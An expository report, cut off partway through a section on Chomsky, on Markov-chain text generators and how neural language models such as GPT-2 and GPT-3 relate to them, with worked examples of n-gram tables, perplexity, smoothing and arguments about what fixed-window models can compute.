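# Markov-chain text generators and early language models: what fluent output does and does not show

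## How a Markov chain writes text

A Markov-chain text generator is a program that writes one word or letter at a time, drawing each at random with odds that depend on the last few it has written. The odds come from a sample text. If "cat" follows half the occurrences of "the" in the sample, the program will write "cat" after "the" about half the time. The mathematics goes back to Andrei Markov, a Russian mathematician who in 1913 counted the vowels and consonants in part of a poem by Pushkin. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the method by hand in 1948 to make imitation English, and from the 1970s programmers ran it on computers, often as a joke.

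Since about 2015, neural language models have produced much better prose. They compute the probabilities with a trained network instead of looking them up in a table. The best-known early ones are OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). They too write one piece at a time by drawing from a list of probabilities, and people have often described them as very large Markov chains. That description bears on how much a reader can infer from a machine's fluent text about whether the text is right, or about what else the machine can do. The older Markov-chain generators are a good place to start because anyone can inspect every number inside them.

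A language model is anything that assigns probabilities to the next token given the text so far. A token is the unit that the model reads and writes, such as a character, a word or a piece of a word. By this definition, a table of counts and GPT-3 are both language models. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "the cat" is a 2-gram, or bigram. An n-gram model is a language model whose probabilities come from counts of n-grams in a sample text.

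### Counting, dividing and drawing

A very small sample of text might be "the cat sat on the mat . the cat ate the rat ." If each full stop counts as a token, the sample has 13 tokens and a vocabulary of eight. The simplest interesting generator looks only at the last token written. To build it, we count how often each possible next token follows a given token in the sample, then divide those counts by their total.

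| Last token | What follows it in the sample | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| the | cat (2), mat (1), rat (1) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| cat | sat (1), ate (1) | 1/2, 1/2 |
| sat | on (1) | 1 |
| on | the (1) | 1 |
| ate | the (1) | 1 |
| mat | . (1) | 1 |
| rat | . (1) | 1 |
| . | the (1) | 1 |

The probability of token w after context c is the number of times w follows c, divided by the number of times anything follows c.

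To write text, the program starts with "the" and generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 means "cat", one between 0.5 and 0.75 means "mat", and anything higher means "rat". Drawing a token according to its probability is called sampling. If the number is 0.31, the program writes "cat", moves to the row for "cat", and draws again, repeating this until it reaches a full stop.

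The program can write "the cat ate the mat ." Given the opening "the", the probability of this sentence is the product of the five draws: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/16. The sentence is grammatical, but it does not occur in the sample, and it is false in the sample's story, where the cat ate the rat. The true sentence, "the cat ate the rat .", also has probability 1/16. The table cannot distinguish the two sentences because the program uses the same row after the second "the" as after the first, so whether the cat sat or ate has no influence on the draw.

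Whether a sentence is grammatical is also partly luck here. Half of this generator's sentences are "the mat ." or "the rat ." Another quarter are complete sentences with one verb. The remaining quarter run on, as in "the cat sat on the cat ate the rat ."

If the program uses the last two tokens as context, only "the cat" has more than one follower in the sample. For example, "ate the" is followed only by "rat", and "on the" only by "mat". So when the program starts from "the cat", every sentence it writes is a copy of one of the two in the sample. It can repeat the first sentence several times before writing the second, but it cannot continue after "rat ." because the sample ends there and the table has no row for that context. The programmer has to tell it to stop or start again.

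In any n-gram generator, a longer context makes the output more grammatical and coherent, but it also leaves fewer choices at each step, until the generator only copies its training text. With a larger training text, the context can be longer before this happens, because each context has more continuations.

The order of a model is the number of preceding tokens on which the next one depends, so the first generator above has order 1 and the second has order 2. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. In the order-1 generator, the state is the last token. The order-2 generator is also a Markov chain if its state is defined as the last two tokens. For example, it moves from the state "the cat" to "cat sat" or "cat ate". The state can be redefined this way for any fixed order, but a higher order requires many more states.

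### Vowels and consonants in Pushkin

Markov developed his chains to rebut Pavel Nekrasov, not to produce text, as Brian Hayes recounts in *First Links in the Markov Chain* (American Scientist, 2013). The law of large numbers holds that an average settles down as the number of trials grows. Nekrasov, a Moscow mathematician who had trained in a theological seminary, believed that it applied only to independent events. Since crime figures and other social statistics do settle down, he concluded in 1902 that the acts behind them must be independent of one another, and hence freely willed. In 1906 Markov proved, first for a system with two states, that averages can also settle when each event depends on the one before.

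In 1913 he supplied a real example. He took the first 20,000 letters of *Eugene Onegin*, Pushkin's novel in verse, dropped the spaces and punctuation, and sorted every letter into one of two classes. He found 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants. Then he went through the unbroken string again and counted 1,104 places where a vowel followed a vowel. Had neighbouring letters been independent, there would have been about 3,731 such places, more than three times as many. Dividing the counts gives the table for an order-1 chain:

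| Current letter | Next is a vowel | Next is a consonant |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| Consonant | 66.3% | 33.7% |

If this chain runs for long enough, the share of vowels approaches 0.663 / (0.663 + 0.872), or about 43 per cent, whether it starts from a vowel or a consonant. Markov counted the same share in the poem. The average settles even though the letters depend on one another, which was Markov's point against Nekrasov.

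He also measured how much the vowel count varies from one stretch of text to another. Because vowels and consonants tend to alternate, the counts should vary less than they would for independent letters, and they do. In the order-1 chain the variance should be 0.303 of the independent value. Sabatini (2026), in *Markov reads Puškin, again*, recounted the same 76 stanzas by computer in a modern-spelling edition and also got 0.303. At order 2, Markov's figure was 0.195 and the recount's is 0.199, which is close agreement for a hand count that took several days. Markov's order-2 coefficients also show a pattern that the order-1 chain misses. After one consonant, the next letter is another consonant about a third of the time, but after two in a row this falls to about 13 per cent.

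Markov did not explain any of this. Link, in *Traces of the Mouth*, attributes the regularity to the physical limits of speech, which prevent people from combining letters freely. If Link is right, even this crude table captures a fact about language, although it contains no Russian words.

### Shannon opens books at random

Shannon reversed the procedure and used the probabilities to generate text. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) deals with telegraphs and telephones, and it sets meaning aside at the outset as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Shannon focused on how predictable a stream of symbols is, because a predictable stream takes less capacity to send. To show that random processes can come close to a language, he built a series of samples using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space.

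| Shannon's name for the sample | What sets the odds | Order | How the sample begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order, letters | Nothing; all symbols equally likely | 0 | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| First-order, letters | Letter frequencies | 0 | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| Second-order, letters | The preceding letter | 1 | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE |
| Third-order, letters | The preceding two letters | 2 | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
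| First-order, words | Word frequencies | 0 | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD |
| Second-order, words | The preceding word | 1 | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

The first and third columns differ because people count order in two ways. Shannon numbered his approximations by the length of the n-gram, so he called a text built from pairs of letters "second-order". Mathematicians count only the tokens that come before the new one, so for them the same text has order 1. Older writing on text generators often follows Shannon, so a "third-order" generator may look back two tokens or three. The mathematicians' count is the usual one today, and this report uses it from here on.

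Shannon made the first two samples with a book of random numbers and, for the second, a table of letter frequencies. For the others he used an easier method. He opened a book at random, picked a letter on the page and wrote it down. He then opened the book at another page, read until he found that letter, and wrote down the letter after it. He repeated this with each new letter, turning to another page each time. To use a context of two letters, he searched for the pair.

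A Markov chain can be run without a table of counts by starting at a random spot in a book, reading forward to the next occurrence of the context, and copying what comes next. This is very nearly the same as drawing from the table, because a word or letter that often follows the context in the book also often follows it where the search stops. The match is not exact because a search from a random spot is more likely to stop at occurrences that come after a long gap.

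Shannon remarked that the samples have reasonably good structure "out to about twice the range" built into them. The letter-pair process guarantees only that each pair of letters is plausible, yet four-letter stretches of its output usually fit into real sentences. In the last sample only adjacent words constrain each other, yet Shannon described the ten-word stretch "attack on an English writer that the character of this" as not at all unreasonable. He judged this by eye from one short sample of each kind, and the ten-word stretch is the best part of its sample. Still, his observation has held up in one respect, since readers will find a sentence in a string whose parts agree only with their neighbours. Shannon wanted to go further, but "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage".

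Shannon concluded that a sufficiently complex random process can represent a source of messages satisfactorily. That was enough for an engineer designing codes, but the linguist Noam Chomsky soon objected to it as a claim about English grammar.

### From books to programs

Computers removed the labour, but people were surprisingly slow to use them for this. *A Brief History of Markov Chains*, a timeline of generators, records that the composers Lejaren Hiller and Robert Baker used a computer to string speech sounds together for a cantata in 1963. Its first clear case of a machine writing text from the statistics of a source text dates from the 1970s.

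The earliest description is a note by the programmer Bill Gosper in Beeler, Gosper and Schroeppel (1972), *HAKMEM*, a collection of tricks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gosper's program took the last three letters typed, searched for a random occurrence of them in a text, typed the letter that came next, and repeated. This is Shannon's book method at order 3. As Gosper notes, every four-letter string in the output must occur in the original.

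Gosper wrote the note because the program had typed BANANANANANANANANA and would not stop. The text editor that did the searching resumed each search after the end of the previous match, so it found only the first ANA in "banana" and missed the one overlapping it. The program therefore always typed N after ANA. The text contained only one NAN, which was followed by an A, and that led back to ANA. A fault in the search caused this loop, but any n-gram generator can get stuck in one if the sample contains a cycle in which every step has only one continuation.

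William Bennett's 1976 textbook *Scientific and Engineering Problem-Solving with the Computer* is the timeline's first clear example of the whole method on a computer. What appears to be a typed extract from the book, on York University's course pages, adapts the old idea of monkeys at typewriters. It uses 28 symbols (the letters, the space and the apostrophe) and a separate typewriter for each symbol the monkey may have struck last. Each typewriter's keys are in proportion to how often each symbol comes next in Act III of *Hamlet*. The typewriter used after a space, for example, has 6,934 keys, and 627 of them are A's. After each keystroke, the monkey switches to the typewriter for the symbol it just struck.

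The *Hamlet* monkeys produced "MY ACT MOUND HARCISTHER" and some accidental obscenities. Tables built from Italian, German and French texts gave strings that contained hardly any real words but were still recognisably Italian, German and French. So text begins to look like a particular language at order 1, well before it makes sense. The table grows quickly with the length of the run, from 784 cells for pairs of symbols to 21,952 for triples, 614,656 for runs of four and about 17 million for runs of five. In 1976 anything beyond triples was hard to contemplate. Most of the cells are empty; in the *Hamlet* table only about 291 of the 784 pairs occur to any appreciable extent.

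Bennett counted order the older way. In *The Monkey Writer Gang*, a letter to American Scientist, Steier (2013) recalls the "fourth-order Edgar Allan Poe monkeys" of a 1977 article by Bennett. By the modern count, those monkeys have order 3, the same as Gosper's program.

Hayes popularized the idea in 1983 with a Scientific American column on "the fine art of turning literature into drivel". His program used a seed of k letters to find the right row of the table, drew the next letter, added it to the right-hand end of the seed and dropped the letter at the left-hand end. He learned only afterwards, from the editor of the magazine's Russian edition, that the method descended from Markov. In November 1984 Hugh Kenner and Joseph O'Rourke published the source code of a generator called Travesty in the Byte article "A Travesty Generator for Micros", so that anyone with a home computer could try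 it. Mark V. Shaney, a generator whose output was posted to Usenet discussion groups, also appeared that year.

### Measuring prediction

Drivel is fun to read but hard to compare. For that one needs a number, and Shannon had supplied most of it in 1948. Let a model assign probability p to a text of N tokens, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens one after another. Then log₂(1/p) / N is the average number of bits per token that the model needs to encode the text. For a long text from a source whose probabilities the model has exactly right, this figure approaches the entropy of the source, the average uncertainty about the next symbol. Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone:

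perplexity = (1/p)^(1/N) = 2^(bits per token)

Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options that would make the next token just as hard to predict, so lower is better. In the toy example, "the cat ate the mat ." has probability 1/16 over five draws. That is 4 bits in all, or 0.8 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Guessing blindly among the eight tokens of the vocabulary would give 8. The sentence is false, but it scores very well because perplexity measures how closely a text resembles the sample, and this sentence resembles it very closely.

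In the sample, only a full stop ever follows "rat", so the probability of "ate" after "rat" is zero. The sentence "the rat ate the cat ." therefore has a probability of zero and an infinite perplexity. A single unseen pair has this effect on a text of any length. Smoothing avoids the problem by giving some probability to n-grams that never occurred in the sample. The oldest method adds one to every count. The row for "rat" then has a total of 9 instead of 1, "ate" gets 1/9, and the sentence has a perplexity of about 6.3. However, the perplexity of "the cat ate the mat ." rises from 1.7 to about 4.8, because adding one to every count takes a great deal of probability away from the pairs that did occur in the sample.

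Less strict methods combine predictions from different orders. In the sample, only "mat" follows "on the", so an order-2 model gives it probability 1. An order-1 model looks only at "the" and gives 1/2 to "cat" and 1/4 each to "mat" and "rat". Averaging the two predictions gives "mat" 5/8, "cat" 1/4 and "rat" 1/8. The generator mostly follows the longer context but can still write phrases that don't appear in the sample, such as "on the cat".

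In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated how low the score could go for English, starting with what counting could achieve. With 27 symbols and no knowledge of their frequencies, prediction takes 4.76 bits per letter. Using letter frequencies lowers this to 4.03 bits, the preceding letter to 3.32, and the preceding two letters to about 3.1. As perplexities, these are 27, 16, 10 and about 9. Frequency tables for longer runs of letters did not exist, so Shannon used a person's predictions instead, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language knows an enormous amount about its statistics.

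The subject saw the start of a passage and kept guessing the next letter until the guess was right, while the experimenter recorded the number of tries. In one passage of 102 symbols, 79 first guesses were correct. In the main experiment, on samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the rate of correct first guesses rose from 36 per cent with two letters known to 80 per cent with a hundred known. To convert guesses to bits, Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list of tries (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on), the twin could reconstruct the text. The text therefore contains no more information than the list, which is mostly ones. This gives an upper bound on the entropy, and a related argument gives a lower one. With a hundred letters known, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter, or a perplexity between about 2.5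 and 1.5. Shannon had proved the lower bound only for a perfect guesser and acknowledged considerable sampling error.

Later estimates have stayed close to that range. Kontoyiannis (2025), in *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, lists a large repetition of the guessing experiment in 2019, which gave 1.22 bits, and an estimate of 0.863 bits from using a neural language model, Mistral 7B, to compress text. The figures come from different texts, and an estimate from a model would be too low if its training data included the test passages, so the third decimal place is unreliable. The gap from Shannon's tables is still clear, since a table of letter triples reaches about three bits per letter, while people and neural networks reach about one when given a long stretch of preceding text.

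Kontoyiannis uses the lower figure to work out how rare fluent text is. At 0.863 bits per character, there are about 10^26 typical English strings of 100 characters, out of 10^143 possible strings of letters and spaces. A monkey that typed only typical English would take about three hours on average to produce "To be or not to be", while one hitting keys at random would need 4.2 × 10^17 years. A generator that writes fluently has therefore ruled out nearly all possible strings. But about 10^26 remain, and a string can be typical in this statistical sense whether or not it is true.

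### Neural language models

An n-gram model keeps a separate row for every context and shares nothing between rows, so the words that follow "the cat" in the training text don't help it predict what follows "the kitten". A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word contexts and 125 trillion three-word contexts, most of which will never appear in any sample. Smoothing fills these gaps, but only by falling back on shorter contexts.

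Instead of looking up a row, a neural language model turns each token of the context into a list of numbers and passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The numbers used in the multiplications are the model's weights, which are set by training. The training program takes a stretch of real text, has the model compute probabilities for the next token, and finds the probability p given to the token that actually came next. The penalty is log(1/p). The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty and moves on to the next stretch, billions of times over. Apart from the choice of logarithm base, the average penalty is the bits-per-token figure from before, so reducing it also reduces perplexity.

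Because all contexts share the same weights, training that improves the prediction after "the cat" also affects the prediction after "the kitten", and the model gives sensible probabilities after word sequences that never occur in its training text. This is the main practical difference from a table of counts. The other is how much preceding text the model can use. Its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, was 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3. The character-level networks that attracted public attention in 2015 read one character at a time and, instead of the text itself, carried forward a fixed-size list of numbers that they updated at each step.

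The writing loop, however, is the one Hayes programmed in 1983. Compute the probabilities for the next token, draw one, add it to the end of the text, drop the oldest token if the window is full, and start again. In Scientific American's *A Random Walk through the English Language*, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg therefore calls what GPT-3 learns "a gigantic Markov chain", one that picks the next word after a sequence of 500 where Shannon's picked a letter after two. (The 500 is loose; 2,048 tokens come to roughly 1,500 English words.)

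Programmers often adjust the probabilities before the program draws a token. They usually do this with a temperature, T, raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the toy row for "the" changes from 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 to 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, so "cat" comes up more often. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token. If the tie after "cat" goes to "sat", the order-1 cat generator then repeats "the cat sat on" until it is stopped. Early neural models fell into the same kind of repetition at low temperatures.

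## What it means to say a language model is a Markov chain

Ellenberg offered "a gigantic Markov chain" as a description of GPT-3. Other people turn the same description into an argument about what language models cannot do:

1. A model with a fixed context window of k tokens bases its next-token probabilities only on the last k tokens.
2. That makes it a Markov chain of order k.
3. Markov chains only reproduce surface statistics, that is, which words tend to follow which in a sample text.
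4. So the model only reproduces surface statistics.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct for any model that writes alone within a fixed window, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Step 3 holds for small tables of counts, such as the cat generator, but the definition of a Markov chain does not imply it. Step 4 does not follow, because "Markov chain" means a kind of random process in step 2 and a program that takes its probabilities from counts in a sample text in step 3.

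### Why a fixed window makes a chain

GPT-2 gives the same next-token probabilities for any two texts that end in the same 1,024 tokens, because the program cuts off everything before them.

In *Transformers as Markov processes*, a philosopher uses pseudocode for a GPT to work through why the model is a Markov chain. The number of possible windows is finite because the input is cut to a fixed length. The weights stay the same from one token to the next, so a given window always leads to the same probabilities. As with the cat generator, the order depends on how a state is defined: it is 1 if the state is a whole window and 1,024 if it is a single token. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model with a limited vocabulary and window is equivalent to a Markov chain, whatever network computes the probabilities.

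Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, built a version small enough to inspect in his 2023 notebook *GPT as a finite-state Markov chain*, which ArthurChiao (2023), in *GPT 是如何工作的*, translated into Chinese. Its only tokens are 0 and 1, and its window is three tokens long, so there are eight full windows, from 000 to 111. Feeding in each window and noting the two probabilities that come out gives the complete chain. Karpathy trained the network, which has 12,656 weights, for 50 steps on the sequence 111101111011110. A table of counts from the same sequence is also a chain of order 3, but its numbers are different:

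| Last three tokens | Times followed by a token in the training text | Chance of 1 next, by counting | Chance of 1 next, from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 6 | 50% | 45% |
| 101 | 2 | 100% | 79% |
| 000 | 0 | no row | 73% |

With more training, the first two rows would come closer to the counts. The third row has no count to approach, because 000 never appears in the training data. Before training, the network gave 0 and 1 almost equal chances after 000. Training on other windows moved the odds to about three to one, because all windows share the same weights. This example has no right answer for 000, so the result is not evidence that the network predicts well there. It does show that a network produces probabilities for every context, including those absent from its training data. Karpathy notes that almost all inputs to a GPT in real use are absent from its training data.

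Theorems about finite chains also apply to these models. Markov's vowel chain settles at 43 per cent vowels wherever it starts. Zekri and colleagues prove that a language model's chain also settles. As the model generates more text, the probability of each window approaches a fixed value that does not depend on the prompt. They trained a toy model, also with two tokens and a window of three, on digits, each of which depends on whether the sum of the previous three is odd or even. The model settled after 30 steps at temperature 2 and after 300 at temperature 1, but had not settled after a million at temperature 0.2.

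The guarantee that a model eventually loses track of its prompt has no practical meaning for a real model. It depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another by replacing every token. For GPT-2, that probability is at most one in 10^4,814, so the guarantee applies only after more than 10^4,800 tokens. The model may lose track of its prompt far sooner, but the theorem does not establish when.

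*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (Nardo, 2023) describes a more visible consequence. If GPT-3's window contains 2,048 zeros, the most likely next token is another zero. The program adds it, drops the oldest zero, and ends up with the same window as before. A reader sees the text grow from 3,000 zeros to 5,000, but the network's input never changes, so at temperature zero it will never write anything else. The same happens with "the dog and the dog and", except that the chain cycles through three windows. These limits follow from the Markov property, but they concern what a model loses when text leaves its window, not what it can do with the text inside.

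### A table nobody could fill

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a table of order 2 already needs about 2.5 billion rows. For the full window the number is

50,257^1,024 ≈ 10^(1,024 × 4.7012) ≈ 10^4,814.

The visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most of these windows are gibberish that no one will ever type, but excluding them still leaves more than 10^1,000 typical English passages of that length, assuming the 0.863 bits per character that Kontoyiannis used and roughly four characters to a token.

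Zekri and colleagues make the same comparison for GPT-3. Its chain has about 10^9,632 transitions with a probability above zero, and they put its training text at 5 × 10^11 tokens, each of which can supply at most one observation. Except in repeated passages, such as quotations and copied web pages, a full-length window occurs in the training text at most once. A table of counts at this order would copy its source word for word, as the order-2 cat generator did, and stop as soon as the text departed from it.

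So the probabilities have to come from a rule that also covers windows outside the training text. In GPT-3, that rule is a network with 175 billion weights, far too few to store a separate entry for every possible window. The model's output for a new window therefore depends on which windows it learned to treat as similar.

The blog post *LLMs and Markov Chains* (2025) accepts that a whole window can serve as the state but calls this "a cheat", because with enough states anything becomes a Markov chain. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of a million tokens, the post counts 10^5,000,000 states and says that nearly every transition among them would have a probability of 0 or 1. That would be true of a table filled by counting, but a neural model turns scores into probabilities with a formula that gives every token some chance in every context. The objection therefore makes the same mistake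 as step 3 by treating the chain and the counts as one thing. The post is right, though, that the label alone tells us little about a model with so many states.

### Counting is one way to get the probabilities

A Markov chain of order k is any rule that assigns next-token probabilities to each run of k tokens. The definition does not specify where the probabilities come from. Someone can count them in a sample, smooth the counts, ask a person to guess as Shannon did, train a network, or write them down by hand. Each method yields a Markov chain of order k, but the chains may behave very differently.

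This distinction came up in a Hacker News thread, *How are Markov chains so different from tiny LLMs?* One commenter quotes the strong form of step 3, that Markov chains "will ONLY generate sequences that existed in the source", and points out that it is false even for tables of counts. The cat generator's "ate the mat" is a counterexample. Another commenter comes closer to the real problem, writing that counting which word follows a sequence is one way to derive a chain from a text, "but not the only one".

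The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who has worked on such models for decades, draws the same distinction in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). One of his headings contrasts "It's Just a Markov Model" with "You Can Do That with Just a Markov Model!?!!?!" He calls current language models finite-order Markov models without reservation. Anyone who fits such a model by direct counting, he explains, keeps running into contexts that never came up before. The network deals with these through "some sort of complicated implicit smoothing across contexts". People tried many kinds of smoothing on n-gram models, but as far as Shalizi knows, none came close to current results.

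Zekri and colleagues try to quantify this advantage. Learning a chain by counting takes an amount of data that grows in proportion to the number of states, which is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the window length. Their bound for a neural model grows only in proportion to the vocabulary size. The bound assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that no token becomes too improbable, so it is better read as an explanation of why such learning is possible than as a prediction for any real model.

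They also gave Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, a sequence drawn from a Markov chain and compared the model's predictions for the next step with the chain's true probabilities. The weights stayed fixed, so the model could learn about the chain only from the sequence in its context window. On a chain with three states, Gemma did about as well as simply counting the transitions in the sequence, but on one with 700 states it did clearly better.

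The 700 states were positions in a random walk along a line, where neighbouring positions behave alike. A method that uses this similarity can learn about one state from another, which counting does not do. For chains with no pattern, counting is already close to the best possible method, so Gemma's gain must have come from the pattern. The choice of method matters so much for text because language is full of such regularities.

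### What a chain of fixed order can compute

A computer with limited memory is also a chain of this kind, as Karpathy notes in his notebook. The contents of its memory are the state, and the processor determines the next state, so every transition has probability 1 or 0. If a language model's context window is counted as its memory, GPT-2 has about 2 kilobytes. GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window has about 64 kilobytes, as much as a Commodore 64 home computer.

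Suppose a text consists only of sums of two ten-digit numbers, each followed by its answer in eleven digits. The 32 tokens before the last digit of an answer are all from the same sum. They are the 20 digits of the two numbers, a plus sign, an equals sign and the first ten digits of the answer. A short program can take the last 32 tokens, find the two numbers, add them column by column and give probability 1 to the correct next digit. When an answer is complete, the program draws the digits of a new sum at random.

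The adding program is a Markov chain of order 32, and it never gets a sum wrong. A table counted from a billion sums would have no row for practically any new one, because there are 10^20 possible sums. The program and the table are both Markov chains of the same order over the same tokens, but the program computes correct answers to sums the table has never counted. A Markov chain can therefore do more than reproduce surface statistics.

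That example is a program written by hand, whereas GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads gather information from earlier positions in the window. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that assigns exactly the same probability to every text. Their simplest construction has one layer and n−1 heads, each of which reads a different one of the n−1 preceding positions. Together the heads identify the context, and the network then selects the matching row of the table. Another version uses one head and n−1 layers, each of which passes the earlier tokens one position further along.

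The proof assumes attention that can ignore most positions entirely, whereas the usual kind gives every position at least a little weight. The constructed network also represents a context with as many numbers as the table has rows. For an order-2 model over GPT-2's vocabulary, that is 2.5 billion numbers, while the smallest GPT-2 uses 768. Svete and Cotterell do not suggest that trained models work this way, and how closely trained models follow n-gram counts has to be measured.

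The theorem gives a lower bound on what transformers can do. It proves that some transformer can do whatever a table of counts can do, but it sets no limit on what else transformers can do. It therefore does not prove that language models are n-gram models, which would require the converse.

The length of a transformer's window sets an upper bound on what it can compute. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) prove that the yes-or-no problems a transformer of fixed size can solve with a window of length s are exactly those a Turing machine can solve with about s cells of tape, provided s is at least the length of the input. A bigger problem therefore needs a longer window but no more weights.

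One half of the proof is easy, since a computer with that much memory can store the window and carry out the network's arithmetic. For the other half, Li and Wang use the window as a queue. At each step the oldest token leaves the front and a new one joins the back, so the contents of the tape circulate through the window. The network copies most symbols unchanged and alters the one the Turing machine is working on. Each new token also records the machine's internal state.

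This is slow because one step of the machine can require writing about s tokens. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, later reduced that number to an arbitrarily small power of s, but needed a larger network. In both papers, the mathematicians chose the weights themselves. Theorems about the architecture cannot establish whether training on ordinary text ever finds such weights.

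The four-step argument therefore fails at step 3. Its conclusion might still be true of a particular model, but showing that would require evidence about that model, not just the definition.

### Memory outside the window

The character-level networks of 2015 do not fit step 1, because they carry forward a list of numbers instead of a window of text. A character from thousands of steps back can still affect the next one, so the networks are not Markov chains of any fixed order over characters. But given the current list, the earlier text makes no further difference, so the sequence of lists is a Markov chain of order 1. If being a Markov chain proved that a model captures only surface statistics, it would prove the same of these networks and of any other computer program.

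Shalizi gives an example of what this kind of memory can add. In the "even process", a coin toss decides whether to write 0 or 1, and every 1 chosen this way is followed by a second 1, so the 1s come in blocks of even length. Predicting the next symbol takes a single bit of memory, which records whether the length of the current block is odd or even so far. No chain of finite order over the symbols gets the process exactly right, because a long enough block fills the whole context and leaves out where the block began. The error can be tiny because long blocks are rare. After a 0, the chance that the next 1,024 symbols are all 1s is 2^−512, or about one in 10^154. Shalizi worries that a model with a longer context improves its approximation by learning ever more special cases, when one lasting bit would be enough. He does not know whether this matters in practice.

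A model can get around the problem by writing notes in its text. If it writes "odd" or "even" after every symbol, the next symbol depends only on the latest note, and the next note depends on the previous note and the symbol between them. The text with its notes is a chain of order 2, and deleting the notes leaves exactly the even process. Current models that write out intermediate steps before answering can use their own text as memory in the same way, as long as the notes stay inside the window.

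Most systems in use also have a program around the model that decides what goes into the window. Cui, Wei and He (2026) analyse the model and this program together in the conference paper *Position*. They object to statements that "transformers" can compute anything, because such proofs usually let the window or the numerical precision grow with the problem, while a real model has a fixed size. With a fixed-size model, what the whole system can compute depends heavily on the surrounding program. If the program replaces older text with a summary when the window fills up, as several coding assistants do, the memory stays the same size however long the input is. If it keeps the full text and moves the window along it, adding new tokens at the far end, the memory grows in proportion to the input.

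The Markov chain describes only the stretches where the model writes alone, because text from outside isn't drawn from the model's probabilities. Karpathy points out that the finite-state analysis quickly breaks down once a search engine can add text to the context window. A user's next message also adds outside text.

Tools make the question of computing power fairly trivial. As Cui and colleagues observe, a system that can run Python code can compute anything that any computer can, whatever model it contains, because Python supplies the power. This would be true even of a system built around the order-1 cat generator, which would never write a line of working code.

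## Whether sounding like English requires grammar

Shannon's samples read more like English as the context grew, which suggested that a long enough context might produce English itself. Noam Chomsky, a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected that idea in 1956 in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, which defined a grammar as a device that produces all the sentences of a language and no other strings. He claimed that no machine with a finite number of states can be a grammar of English and, separately, that we can learn nothing about grammar from statistics about which words follow which. People often treat these claims as one argument, but the first still stands, while the second, as Chomsky stated it, does not.

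### Counting the states

A finite-state machine moves from one state to another and writes a word at each move. The cat generator is a finite-state machine with one state for each of its eight tokens. Every Markov chain of fixed order over a finite vocabulary is also a finite-state machine. Chomsky's argument is only about which strings such a machine can write, regardless of their probabilities.

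English has words that come in pairs, such as "if" and "then" or "either" and "or". A whole sentence can stand between the two halves of a pair, and that sentence may contain a pair of its own: "If either the train is late or the road is closed, then we will miss the start." After the words "If either", the writer still owes an "or" and then a "then". With two opening words there are four possibilities:

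| Opening words, in order | Closing words still to come, in order |
|---|---|
| if … if | then … then |
| if … either | or … then |
| either … if | then … or |
| either … either | or … or |

If a machine is in the same state after "if … either" as after "either … if", it can continue both openings in the same ways, because the state is all it carries forward. So if it can finish the "if … either" sentence correctly, it can also put that ending on the "either … if" sentence, where the closing words come in the wrong order. To avoid this, the machine needs a different state for each of the four possible two-word openings. Each further opening word doubles the number, so m nested pairs need at least 2^m states. Ten pairs need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. If English sets no limit on nesting, no finite number of states is enough.

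Chomsky accepted that a finite-state grammar of English would be possible if sentence length were capped, since a plain list of sentences counts as one, but he thought such a grammar would be too complex to be useful. In *The counterrevolutionary*, a polemic against Chomsky's early work, the mathematician András Kornai complains that Chomsky could protect his argument only by stretching the distinction between what speakers know and what they do. The dispute is therefore over whether English includes sentences that no one could say or follow, such as one nested twenty deep.

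If sounding like English requires grammar, the argument that finite-state models cannot match English exactly applies in full to any model with a finite window. When more than 1,024 tokens separate an "if" from the place for its "then", GPT-2 assigns the same probabilities to the next word as it would if the sentence had begun with "either". But GPT-2's chain has about 10^4,814 states, and very few of the sentences people write need more than a handful of states. The argument therefore rules out a perfect match with English but puts no useful limit on how close an imperfect match can come.

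### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky's claim about statistics is aimed at the imperfect matches. By order 4, a chain of words produces text such as "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms", one of the samples in Miller and Chomsky (1963), *Finitary Models of Language Users*. Chomsky put the growing resemblance down to longer runs coming straight out of the sample text, and considered it beside the point. A theory of grammar has to explain how speakers accept some strings they have never met and reject others. His example was a pair of strings made from the same five words:

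- colorless green ideas sleep furiously
- furiously sleep ideas green colorless

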